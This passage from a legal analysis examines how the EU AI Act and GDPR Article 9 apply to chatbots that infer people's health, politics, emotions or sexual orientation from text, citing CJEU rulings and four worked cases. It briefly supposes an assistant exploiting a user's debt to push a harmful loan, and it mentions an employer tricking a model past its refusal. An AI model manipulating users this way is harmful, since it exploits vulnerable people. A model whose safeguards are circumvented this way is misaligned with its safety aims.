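Point (c), which bans social scoring, is the most likely to matter. It covers the evaluation or classification of people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics, so a trait that a chatbot guessed can count as much as one the person disclosed. The ban applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. It covers private companies as well as public authorities.

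Suppose a housing company has a chatbot rate every prospective tenant's reliability from years of their posts in football and cooking forums, and turns away those with low scores. This probably meets the conditions, since the posts have nothing to do with renting a flat. A single question about one person is less likely to meet them, because the ban refers to a social score and an evaluation over time. Under recital 31, the ban also should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, but a company whose evaluation breaches the GDPR would find it hard to rely on that.

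Point (d) bans assessing or predicting the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A police officer would break this ban by pasting a man's posts about music and money troubles into a language model and asking how likely he is to commit a burglary. If the man had offered stolen goods for sale in the same posts, the officer would have a fact linked to a crime and could use AI to help assess it. The European Commission excludes predictions about places and about administrative offences from the ban. An employer who asks whether an applicant is likely to steal comes close to breaking the ban, since theft is a crime, but whether the ban applies to a private company depends on the circumstances.

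Points (a) and (b) concern how an inference is used. Point (a) bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and point (b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and both apply even if the system was not designed to have this effect. If a user's conversation with an assistant reveals that he is in debt, and the assistant uses this to press him into a loan he cannot repay, its provider may breach point (b). Exploiting long-lasting depression could also fall under point (b), because it may count as a disability. Political opinion and sexual orientation are not listed as vulnerabilities, so a case about exploiting them would normally have to rely on point (a).

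The harm requirement excludes many cases. For example, the false answer about flights to Hawaii in Chen and colleagues' experiment would not meet it, because an unnecessary stopover is not significant harm.

The European Commission considered AI companions and mental health chatbots in its review after a member state and several other respondents raised them. It concluded that the most harmful ones may fall under points (a) and (b), and that most self-help chatbots would not fit any entry on the high-risk list. It intends to monitor them and collect more evidence.

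### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The legislators amended Article 5 in 2026 but left its eight original bans unchanged. Parliament approved the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines had been public for 17 months by then, so the legislators could have overruled the Commission's position on text. That they didn't is weak evidence that they agreed with it, because they had reopened the article to deal with sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

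Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaches the two new bans if its system is intended to produce the banned material, or if this is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaches them only by using the system for that purpose, so accidental results don't count. Point (f) has no such rule, so an employer whose software infers emotions by accident has to rely on the Commission's stadium example.

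The amending law also postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Annex III includes emotion recognition outside work and education, biometric categorisation by health or ethnic origin, and many uses in recruitment and staff management. The recruitment and staff management entries do not depend on biometric data, so they will cover some systems that analyse applicants' writing, but companies have until December 2027 to comply.

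This delay did not cover the duty to tell people about an emotion recognition system. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the only transparency duty given extra time is the marking of AI-generated content. A company that analyses its customers' voices for anger should therefore already be telling them.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. In May that year, the member states were still choosing their authorities. Under the new law, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most companies that only use such systems. A complaint about a chatbot itself would therefore usually go to the AI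 Office, and a complaint about an employer's use of it to a national authority.

### Two other EU rules that cover written text

The Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 5, but only for digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies that organise people's work through an app. Article 7 of the directive forbids these platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or relating to private conversations. It also forbids them to use personal data to infer traits such as a worker's political opinions, religion, state of health, trade union membership or sexual orientation. These bans apply from recruitment onwards.

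None of these rules requires biometric data, so they cover the words of a typed message. The EU thus adopted a ban on inferring delivery riders' and drivers' emotions from text in the same year as the AI Act, which weakens the argument that such a ban would be unworkable. It also shows that legislators could write one in plain terms when they wanted to.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has done so. A worker in a country that missed the deadline may therefore have to wait to rely on it against a company.

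Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling with special category data, using the GDPR's definitions of profiling and of such data. The ban applies whether the platform worked from posts, photographs or clicks. It covers only showing the advertisement, so a platform that infers a user's religion but does not advertise on that basis has not broken it. Emotions are not special category data unless they amount to information about health, so advertising aimed at people who seem bored or lonely may also fall outside the ban.

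The rule probably covers only some advertising based on chats. It applies to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information for their users and make it available to the public. Facebook is one, so the rule applies when Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements there. Private conversations with a chatbot are not available to the public, so advertisements inside ChatGPT may be outside the rule, though OpenAI has promised to keep them away from sensitive topics.

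### The four cases under Article 5

No ban applies in case A, where a user pastes in a friend's messages and asks whether the friend is gay. Point (g) lists sexual orientation, but it covers only inferences from biometric data, and the messages are text. The user is also acting privately, and so is exempt from a deployer's duties. The European Commission would deny that exemption to someone who used the answer for a crime such as blackmail, but not to someone who only broke data protection law. If the user uploaded a voice message or a photo instead, the user would still be exempt, but the chatbot's provider might be liable under point (g).

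In case B, a recruiter asks what an applicant's posts suggest about politics and health. Points (f) and (g) do not apply, because the posts are text and the question isn't about emotions. The main risk is point (c), which bans social scoring. It may well apply if the recruiter runs every applicant's old posts through the chatbot and rejects people for what it infers, because the posts come from an unrelated context and the treatment is unfavourable. One question about one applicant probably isn't a social score. If the employer is a delivery platform in a country that has implemented the Platform Work Directive, Article 7 of that directive prohibits the platform's automated system from even making the inference.

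Case C comes closest to being banned. A manager pastes in a team's typed messages and asks who is unhappy. The setting is a workplace, unhappiness is an emotion and the manager has no medical or safety reason, so the case meets every condition in the text of point (f). Only the Commission's restriction to biometric data keeps it outside the ban. That restriction will probably hold, but a court is more likely to reconsider it than any other part of the guidelines, and a complaint from an employee would test it well. If the manager uploaded voice messages or typing speeds, the practice would be illegal under the Commission's reading.

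In case D, an assistant concludes from essay drafts that its user is depressed and stores this in its memory. Article 5 does not prohibit this. The assistant worked from text, and an adult writing at home is neither at work nor in an education institution. If a university required its students to use the assistant, point (f) would come closer to applying, because the guidelines treat detecting depression among students as prohibited, but it would still cover only inferences from biometric data. The stored note could later become part of a breach of point (a) or (b) if the assistant used it to manipulate the user in a seriously harmful way.

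## Court and regulator decisions on inferred data under Article 9 GDPR

Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit the assistant in case D from recording that its user is depressed, because the assistant inferred this from text, not biometric data. Article 9 of the GDPR applies to health, political opinions and sexual orientation whether or not the data are biometric, so it can cover a conclusion drawn from any kind of writing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has also extended it to data from which such a conclusion could be drawn. Lawyers disagree about how far this extension goes, which matters a great deal for language models because they can draw some conclusion about the writer from almost any text.

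### A ban with ten exceptions

Article 9(1) prohibits processing special category data. Processing means almost any operation on data, including collecting, storing, consulting and combining them, so pasting someone's messages into a chatbot counts. Article 9(2) lists ten situations in which the ban does not apply. The two that matter most for chatbots are explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. The others concern duties under employment and social security law, emergencies in which someone cannot consent, legal claims, substantial public interests set out in law, health care, public health, research or archiving, and the members of churches, parties and trade unions.

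An exception under Article 9 lifts the ban on processing sensitive data, but the controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, which apply to all personal data. Companies often rely on the Article 6 basis of "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the person concerned. Article 9 has no equivalent exception, so a good commercial reason for learning someone's religion does not lift the ban. Legislators are negotiating an additional exception for AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus.

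Profiling falls under this ban only where it uses or produces special category data, as the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, stated in its 2018 guidelines on profiling. A company can produce such data by inference, for example by estimating people's health from their food shopping records.

The same guidelines state that the Facebook study by Kosinski and colleagues predicted men's sexual orientation correctly 88% of the time. This misreads the study's AUC as its accuracy, but the error does not affect the legal point, because the CJEU later held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct.

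### A partner's name

The CJEU's first major ruling on inferred data concerned a Lithuanian identified as OT, the director of a publicly funded environmental organisation. Lithuanian law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse or partner, and required the Chief Ethics Commission to publish most of each declaration online. OT filed no declaration. The commission found him in breach in February 2018, and he challenged the decision in court, arguing that publication would harm his private life and that of the people he had to name.

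On 1 August 2022, the CJEU held that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly is processing of special category data. A Lithuanian court had asked whether Article 9 covers the name of a person's partner. Names are not on the Article 9 list, but a reader who learns that a man's partner is called Jonas can infer something about both men's sexual orientation. Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" political opinions or religion, which suggests that indirect clues count, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a closer link. The CJEU refused to give some traits less protection because of this difference in wording, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal".

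The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions and trade union membership. The formal answer mentions only sexual orientation, but the reasoning applies to those categories too. It also applies to heterosexual people. A reader can infer a man's orientation from his wife's name about as well as from a husband's name, so the ruling, taken literally, makes every list of married couples special category data.

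### Visits to websites, and guesses that are wrong

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, took action against Facebook's owner, now called Meta, for abusing its dominant position. Meta was collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, partly through cookies, and linking the data to their Facebook accounts. Some of these sites, such as gay dating services and political parties' pages, obviously relate to categories listed in Article 9. The German court that heard Meta's appeal asked whether Article 9 covered this collection and linking.

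In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), the CJEU held in July 2023 that a social network processes special category data when it collects data on users' visits to other websites and apps, if the processing can reveal a trait listed in Article 9 about the user or anyone else. In some cases a visit alone may be enough, even if the user types nothing. The ban applies whether or not the information is correct or the controller is trying to obtain it, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it wanted the data for something else. A chatbot's statement that a woman is a Muslim is therefore special category data about her even if she is an atheist.

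In an opinion before the judgment, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an independent adviser to the court, doubted that it was relevant, or always possible, to separate people who are merely interested in a subject from people who belong to the group, according to JD Supra. On that view, a straight journalist who reads a gay news site would get the same protection as a gay reader.

Under the judgment, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban also applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. Most long chat histories contain at least one sensitive item.

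### Pharmacy orders and probable conclusions

A German pharmacist, trading as Lindenapotheke, sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon that did not require a prescription. A competitor sued, claiming that the pharmacist needed customers' explicit consent because their orders contained health data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether they did, since people also buy such medicines for a partner or a child.

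In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU (2024) ruled that an order linking a medicine to a name or address is health data, even if the customer is only probably the person who will take it. If the medicine is for someone else, the order may reveal that person's health instead, for example when the customer has it delivered to a relative's home. Data qualifies if it can reveal someone's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". The court repeated that neither the accuracy of the information nor the controller's aim matters.

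Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a narrower test that would have excluded hypothetical or imprecise conclusions (Fratini 2024). The court did not follow it, and the law firm Härting describes the court's interpretation of Article 9 as extremely broad. The court gave no figure for how probable a conclusion has to be. Someone who orders hay fever tablets very likely has hay fever or lives with someone who does, but the ruling does not settle whether a clue that raises a conclusion's probability from 5% to 17% would be enough.

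Two later judgments reached different results. In a Romanian case described by Mondaq, a user of an advertising website posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, and the CJEU treated it as sensitive data about her although it was untrue. In July 2026, however, the court ruled on the online publication of doping bans, in a case that ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) traces to a complaint by four Austrian athletes. MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026) reports that the court found that such data are not necessarily health data. Readers can guess from a doping ban what an athlete has taken, so this ruling is the best sign so far that some inferences about a person's body fall outside Article 9.

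### What a person has made public

In the Meta case, the CJEU held that the exception for data a person has "manifestly made public" applies only if the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website does not meet this condition. Clicking a "Like" button meets it only if users have knowingly chosen to show their clicks to an unlimited number of people. The exception covers only data that people publish about themselves, so a woman who posts about her brother's illness does not make his health data public in this sense.

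Facebook regularly showed Maximilian Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded the privacy organisation noyb, advertisements aimed at gay people. It selected them by analysing interests, as his profile did not mention his sexual orientation. Schrems did mention it at a public panel discussion. In October 2024, the CJEU left open the possibility that this remark had made his orientation public, but held that it did not allow the company to process other data about his orientation, collected from other websites and apps, to personalise advertising (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)*, 2024).

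A man who comes out in public has therefore disclosed only his sexual orientation, and companies may not treat that as permission to search the rest of his data for signs of it. The same reasoning should apply when a chatbot reads an applicant's public posts, because the applicant has published the posts but not the conclusions a model draws from them. No court has yet decided this for a language model, and the exception for data a person has manifestly made public is easier to defend where a post plainly states the trait.

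### Computed party preferences and a dating app

Austrian courts have had to judge a written guess about a named person, which the CJEU did not have to do in its four main rulings. From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to calculate the political leanings of the country's residents from social and demographic criteria. It sold the results to organisations for targeted advertising. The algorithm assigned one man, identified in the case as UI, a strong affinity with a particular party. The company had not passed this result on, but UI was offended and felt exposed. He sued for an injunction and €1,000 in compensation.

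The Austrian courts ordered Österreichische Post to stop processing a man's inferred political affinity, and they have treated such scores as data revealing political opinions. In May 2023 the CJEU ruled only on compensation (case C-300/21). It held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, though the damage need not reach a particular level of seriousness.

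Among these decisions, the case UI brought against Österreichische Post most closely resembles inference by a chatbot. UI had not told the company his political views. Its algorithm estimated the political preferences of people like him, and the estimate became data about him when the company attached it to his name. A language model that infers someone's politics from their comments about football does much the same from different evidence.

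In the Norwegian decisions, the data revealed a trait without any calculation. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority (2021) fined Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, 65 million kroner for disclosing users' data to advertising partners. The data included a code identifying the app, which showed that a person was using Grindr. The company appealed. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, a Norwegian appeal court upheld the fine in October 2025 and found that this code was information about both "sexual relations" and "sexual orientation". The code did not show whether a user was gay, bisexual or something else, so Article 9 does not seem to require that data identify a trait precisely.

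On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian authority also fined one of the companies that had received such data. Xandr, now part of Microsoft, ran automated auctions in which advertisers bid for space on a user's screen. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority found that Xandr had processed at least people's use of Grindr, their advertising ID and their IP address. It counted these as data concerning sexual orientation and did not have to show that Xandr had labelled anyone as gay. Xandr relied on consent that Grindr had collected, but that consent was invalid.

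The Norwegian authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner, or about €8.5 million by the decision's own conversion (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions. The authority replied that the company had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It also found that Xandr had deleted records about this processing while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr can still appeal.

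### Broad and narrow readings

In all these decisions, either the data had a close link to the trait or the controller had written the trait down. Language models can also work with distant links, and that is where a broad reading of Article 9 gets into trouble. Let P(z) be the share of people who have trait *z*, and P(z | x) the probability that a writer has it, given text *x*. If data are sensitive whenever they reveal anything at all about the trait, Article 9 covers every text for which

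P(z | x) ≠ P(z)

Almost every text meets this condition for some trait on the list. A post about a football match slightly changes the probability that its author has a particular religion or back pain. A business that used a chatbot to translate the post would therefore need an exception under Article 9, which it would rarely have, since the author has probably never heard of the business.

Requiring a minimum probability, say 50%, does not solve the problem. At a base rate of 5%, a stranger has a 95% chance of not being gay before anyone reads their text, so even a text with no relevant information would "reveal" that they are not gay. If a guess that someone is gay has a 17% chance of being right, it would fall below the minimum, although such guesses are the most likely to harm someone.

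In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that special categories are a dead end, because nearly all personal data become sensitive if the law counts inferences, and companies can easily get around the law if it doesn't. He would replace the list with rules based on how data are used and the harm and risk this causes. His proposal would require new legislation, so it does not tell courts how to apply the current list. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the pharmacy case, also predicts that the broad interpretation will have far-reaching consequences for controllers.

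The CJEU has adopted most of the broad reading, and for a good reason. If a company could escape Article 9 by saying it had no interest in users' sexuality, it could collect the data anyway and change its mind later. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) discusses two possible conditions for treating ordinary data as sensitive. One is that the controller intends to learn the trait, and the other is that the data are a reliable basis for inferring it. The CJEU has since rejected the first condition outright and left little room for the second.

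Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that classifying the input was not enough, and that European law gives people much less control over conclusions about them than over the data they provide. They proposed that when a conclusion invades privacy or damages a reputation and is hard to verify, a company should have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis, why the conclusion is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result. A recruiter who relied on a chatbot's guess about an applicant's health would probably fail on all three counts.

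Two positions fall between these. Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), would look mainly at the controller's purpose, but would also count data as sensitive where a sensitive use is reasonably foreseeable. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users took a similar position. Under the guidelines, a platform that sorts users by supposed religion or politics processes special category data, whether or not it is right about them. Merely holding data from which such traits could be inferred does not count, as long as the platform makes no such inference and takes measures to prevent one. The guidelines predate all four CJEU rulings, and this exception is hard to reconcile with the court's repeated phrase "capable of revealing".

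"Capable of revealing" may refer to a specific connection between certain data and a certain trait, such as the one between a medicine and an illness. On that reading, Article 9 covers data with such a connection and any processing that produces a conclusion about a listed trait. This explains the rulings on the partner's name, the pharmacy orders and Grindr, and it excludes most football posts. The next table applies this reading and the two more extreme ones to three things a language model may do.

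| What the model does | Any clue is enough | Specific link or actual conclusion | Purpose required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could infer a trait, but only translates an ordinary post | Article 9 applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Infers a trait silently and answers differently because of it | Applies | Applies, but is hard to prove | Applies only if someone wanted this |
| States or stores a guess | Applies | Applies | Applies if someone wanted the guess |

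The last column conflicts with what the CJEU has held about a controller's aim, so companies cannot safely rely on it today. It would also exclude most unrequested inferences, including the note in case D.

The middle column fits language models best, though inferences the model doesn't state remain a problem for it. An outsider who sees an unusually low salary recommendation cannot tell whether the model inferred that the user was an immigrant or only registered a mention of debts, and a probe would not settle which. Better evidence would come from tests like those of Yan and colleagues, who suppressed the signal for a race and saw the recommended films change. Regulators can order such tests, but users can't run them on a commercial chatbot.

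### Wrong guesses under Articles 5 and 22

A wrong inference can also breach the principles in Article 5 GDPR, above all accuracy. A controller breaches the accuracy principle if it stores a note that a user is depressed when the user is not, and takes no reasonable steps to correct it.

A controller might try to avoid inaccuracy by storing a probability. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which they often aren't, "17% likely to be gay" can be a fair summary of the evidence about a straight man. But storing a probability doesn't avoid Article 9, because a probability attached to a named man still concerns his sexual orientation. Austrian Post's party affinities were also estimates.

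Some companies may need little accuracy in their advertising profiles. In 2024 noyb complained to the Italian data protection authority about Xandr, and a noyb lawyer told Fortune (2024) that the company could sell the same user as young to one business partner and as old to another. If that is correct, at least one of the two entries breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle, even though age is not on the Article 9 list.

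People can demand the correction of wrong data. In March 2025 the CJEU ruled that an authority must correct a person's gender entry where it is shown to be inaccurate, according to Mondaq. A guess about depression or politics is harder to correct, because the person may have to produce medical records or describe how they vote to disprove it. Asking for erasure is usually better, because Article 17 obliges a controller to erase unlawfully processed data without the person having to show that the guess was wrong.

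Purpose limitation applies whether or not an inference is accurate. A recruiter who analyses someone's cooking forum posts for signs of illness uses them for a very different purpose from the one they were written for. In the Schrems case, the court also relied on data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use no more data than it needs. According to the CJEU's *An online social network such as Facebook cannot use all of the personal data* (2024), a social network may not use all the data it has for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. An assistant that keeps every conclusion from years of conversations is open to the same objection.

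The fairness principle is vaguer but covers harms that the other rules miss. Lee and colleagues' model answered even when its confidence was lowest and its guesses were no better than chance. Presenting such an answer to a manager as an insight is unfair to the employee, whatever trait it concerns.

Article 22 regulates the use of inferences in decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A decision that relies on special category data requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and the controller must also protect the person's rights and interests.

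A language model's inference in a chat is not usually a decision. But in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. The court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection, because the bank often could not explain the score and the agency would not have made the decision.

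Article 22 probably also applies when a company has a model rate 200 job applicants and an employee rejects everyone it rates poorly, because the employee adds nothing of substance to the decision. It probably does not apply when a recruiter reads one application, asks a chatbot one question and weighs the answer against an interview. A mistaken note that changes nothing in the person's life still falls under Articles 5 and 9.

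### Article 9 in cases A to D

Case D is the clearest of the four. The assistant stored a note about depression alongside a user's account, and the note is health data even if the user never mentioned depression or the inference is wrong. The exceptions for data the user has made public and for processing by health professionals do not apply, because the conversation was private and the assistant is not a health professional. That leaves explicit consent. Agreeing to general terms of use would not be enough, since the CJEU requires easily understandable information about the specific purposes. A user could give valid consent by switching on a clearly explained setting for remembering health information, but the user in case D has not done so. Article 9 therefore prohibits the note. If the assistant had only adopted a gentler tone, without storing or stating anything, the answer would depend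 on which reading a court adopts.

Case A also falls under Article 9, because a user asks directly about a friend's sexual orientation and any answer would concern it, whether "yes", "probably" or "no, he seems straight". If the model declines to answer, the question is whether the messages themselves are sensitive. They are on the broadest reading, and on narrower readings only if they contain a specific clue, such as a boyfriend's name. The friend has not consented or published the messages, and no exception in Article 9(2) fits. The household exemption may free the user from the ban, but it does not necessarily cover the company behind the chatbot.

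Because the recruiter in case B asks about an applicant's politics and health, Article 9 covers the answer even though the posts name no party or diagnosis. The recruiter's best argument is that the applicant made the posts public. This is weak after the Schrems ruling because the applicant did not publish the conclusions, and weaker still if the posts appeared under a pseudonym. Consent would not help much either, because an applicant who fears losing the job can hardly refuse freely. Employment law allows employers to check medical requirements for some jobs, but guessing from old posts is not a necessary way to do so. The recruiter's request is therefore prohibited, and if the model complies, its answer breaches Article 9 whether or not it is correct.

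Case C is the hardest because Article 9 does not list unhappiness. However, a report of lasting hopelessness is probably health data, now that the CJEU accepts conclusions that are only probable. The manager does not ask for such a report, but the model may give one, and the manager cannot know in advance whether it will.

The messages may also bring the whole request under Article 9, whatever the model answers. A team's work chat is likely to mention someone's migraine, a planned strike or a day off for Eid. If the manager pastes it in unsorted, the Meta ruling on mixed data suggests that the ban covers the entire text unless an exception applies. The manager could reply that the ruling concerns data that the controller cannot separate when collecting them, and that the sensitive messages here can be separated. A court might well accept this, but it would then expect the manager to have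 removed them. Even if the chat contained no sensitive messages, the request would still raise a problem under Article 5, because employees who write to colleagues about a deadline do not expect a report on their mood.

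## Who answers for an inference: the user, the business or the model's provider

Article 9 of the GDPR binds controllers, and the bans in the AI Act bind providers and deployers. A chatbot's inference about a named person involves the user who pasted in the text, the company that runs the model and often another business between them. Who is responsible for the inference depends on what each of them decided and on whether the user was acting privately.

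### Controllers and processors of a chat

Whether a company is a controller under the GDPR depends on the facts. If a company named as a processor in a contract decides for itself why and how to use the data, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use. For this reason, the Norwegian authority rejected Xandr's defence.

When someone types into a provider's own consumer app, the provider is a controller. It chooses the model, decides how long to keep the conversation and whether to train on it, and designs any memory feature.

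A business whose software sends text to another company's model through an interface (an API) is normally the controller, because it decides why to analyse the text. The provider runs the model on the business's instructions as a processor. If a software firm sells employers a recruitment tool built on the model, the employer is the controller, the software firm is its processor and the model's provider is a sub-processor. Processors must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure and tell the controller immediately if they believe an instruction breaks data protection law. The controller is responsible for finding an exception under Article 9. But a provider that trains its next model on its customers' texts does so for its own purposes, so it is a controller for the training.

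A recruiter who pastes an applicant's posts into a free personal account probably has no processing contract with the provider. The employer normally remains the controller for the recruitment, while the provider is a controller for its consumer service. The employer has then disclosed the applicant's data to another controller, and that disclosure needs its own justification.

An employer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers is the only controller, because it doesn't send the text to the model's developer or anyone else.

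### How far the household exemption reaches

Recital 18 of the GDPR limits the household exemption to activities with no connection to a professional or commercial activity. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant is therefore not exempt, even if he does it at home.

Publishing the result can also end the exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put up web pages about her colleagues that mentioned one woman's foot injury. The CJEU held that the equivalent exemption in the older Data Protection Directive did not cover publication to an indefinite number of people. It also treated the foot injury as health data. A user who asks a chatbot whether a friend is gay is probably exempt if they keep the answer private, but loses the exemption if they post it publicly.

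The household exemption doesn't shield the chatbot's provider. According to recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. That wording leaves open whether the provider is a controller or a processor. If it were only the private user's processor, nobody would be bound by Article 9, because the user is exempt and a processor does not have to justify the purpose of the processing.

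When a user gives a chatbot a friend's messages and asks it to infer something about the friend, there is a case for not holding the provider responsible for the inference. The user chose the friend, the messages and the question, and the provider knew nothing about any of them. People don't expect an email service to answer for gossip in its customers' messages. But an email service delivers what people wrote, whereas a chatbot adds a conclusion that was not in the messages, using associations the model learned when the provider trained it.

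The CJEU's case law favours treating the provider as a controller. In *Google Spain* (2014), the court held that a search engine's operator is a controller for the results it shows about a person, even though a user typed in the name. In the Romanian case about the false advertisement, it treated the website's operator as a controller even though a user had written the advertisement. Both cases concerned public information, whereas a chatbot answers one user, and no court has yet ruled on whether that difference matters. Even so, the provider of a consumer chatbot is probably a controller for the chatbot's answers.

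A court might apply Article 9 to such a provider with some flexibility. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU applied the ban on processing sensitive data to search engine operators only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant after a request from the person concerned. This would do little for the friend in case A, who doesn't know that anyone asked about them. A court could also reasonably expect more from a provider, which can train its model to decline and so has more control over the model's answers than a search engine has over other people's web pages.

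### What the data protection authorities have said

The EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023, after the Italian authority had temporarily stopped the service, and published its report in May 2024. The taskforce said that OpenAI could not shift responsibility for complying with the GDPR to users through terms that make them responsible for what they type. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to assume that people will enter personal data, and it cannot defend itself by saying that its terms prohibited this.

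These views were preliminary, and that part of the report mainly concerns inputs that become part of the model. It therefore supports holding the provider responsible in case A but does not settle the question.

The taskforce also found that warning users about ChatGPT's errors helps with transparency but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Users are likely to take its output about people as fact. The answer "he may be gay, but I could be wrong" is more honest than a plain "yes", but on this view the warning alone does not make the provider compliant.

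Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract that data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Even if a model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to personal data that a company processes when using it, so an employer that pastes in its employees' messages must still comply. A company that uses another company's model should also check, to an appropriate extent, whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB did not analyse special category data or profiling, so the opinion leaves open who is responsible for an inferred diagnosis.

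Under more recent draft guidelines, as described by the data protection certification scheme Europrivacy, data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other records or draw inferences from it. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026. A recruiter who deletes an applicant's name before pasting in the posts is unlikely to pass this test, especially since Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify many pseudonymous writers for a few dollars each.

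### Terms of use and safeguards under the AI Act

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the chatbot's terms didn't allow the use. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of an employer that uses an AI system to infer emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. The ban applies to the employer even if the provider's contract excluded this use. The Commission also expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safeguards, so an employer that uses a trick to get around a model's refusal makes its own position worse.

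Providers have their own duties. They should not put a system on the market, including a general-purpose one, if it is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or if people are reasonably likely to use it directly for a banned practice. The Commission expects them to build in effective, verifiable safeguards, to the extent that the misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude banned uses in their terms and give deployers suitable instructions. Offering a model through an API counts as putting it on the market. A provider outside the EU is covered if it puts a system on the EU market or if the system's output is used in the EU.

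The Commission asks less of providers where a ban depends on a very specific purpose. It includes here the bans in points (d) to (h) of Article 5, such as those on inferring emotions and on biometric categorisation. A provider might not know whether a customer analyses voices in an office or in a clinic, so it may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions. If it learns that a customer is breaking the ban, for instance from a report or its own checks, the Commission expects it to act. The provider may monitor for misuse, but not by watching everything its customers do.

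This reasoning fits point (f) better than point (g). Whether it is legal to infer emotions from a voice depends on where and why someone does it, and a chatbot often lacks that information. Inferring a named person's sexual orientation from a photograph is banned in any setting, apart from an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A provider can have its model decline that request without knowing who is asking, so clauses in its terms look inadequate as the only safeguard.

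The Commission does not list social scoring, in point (c), among the bans tied to a specific purpose. The ordinary standard of feasible safeguards therefore applies, even though a chatbot can rarely determine how an employer will use a rating.

A provider's duties remain even when the user is exempt. The Commission gives the example of an emotion recognition system that an autistic person uses privately. The system is still high-risk and must meet the Act's requirements, although its user has no requirements to meet. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to systems that fall under Article 5, so developers who give such systems away are also bound.

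Under Article 25, a business that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk also takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could have these duties once they apply in December 2027.

### The proposed exception for sensitive data in AI

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR in two ways that matter for chatbots. Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception to the ban on processing special category data. A company would need both provisions to process such data.

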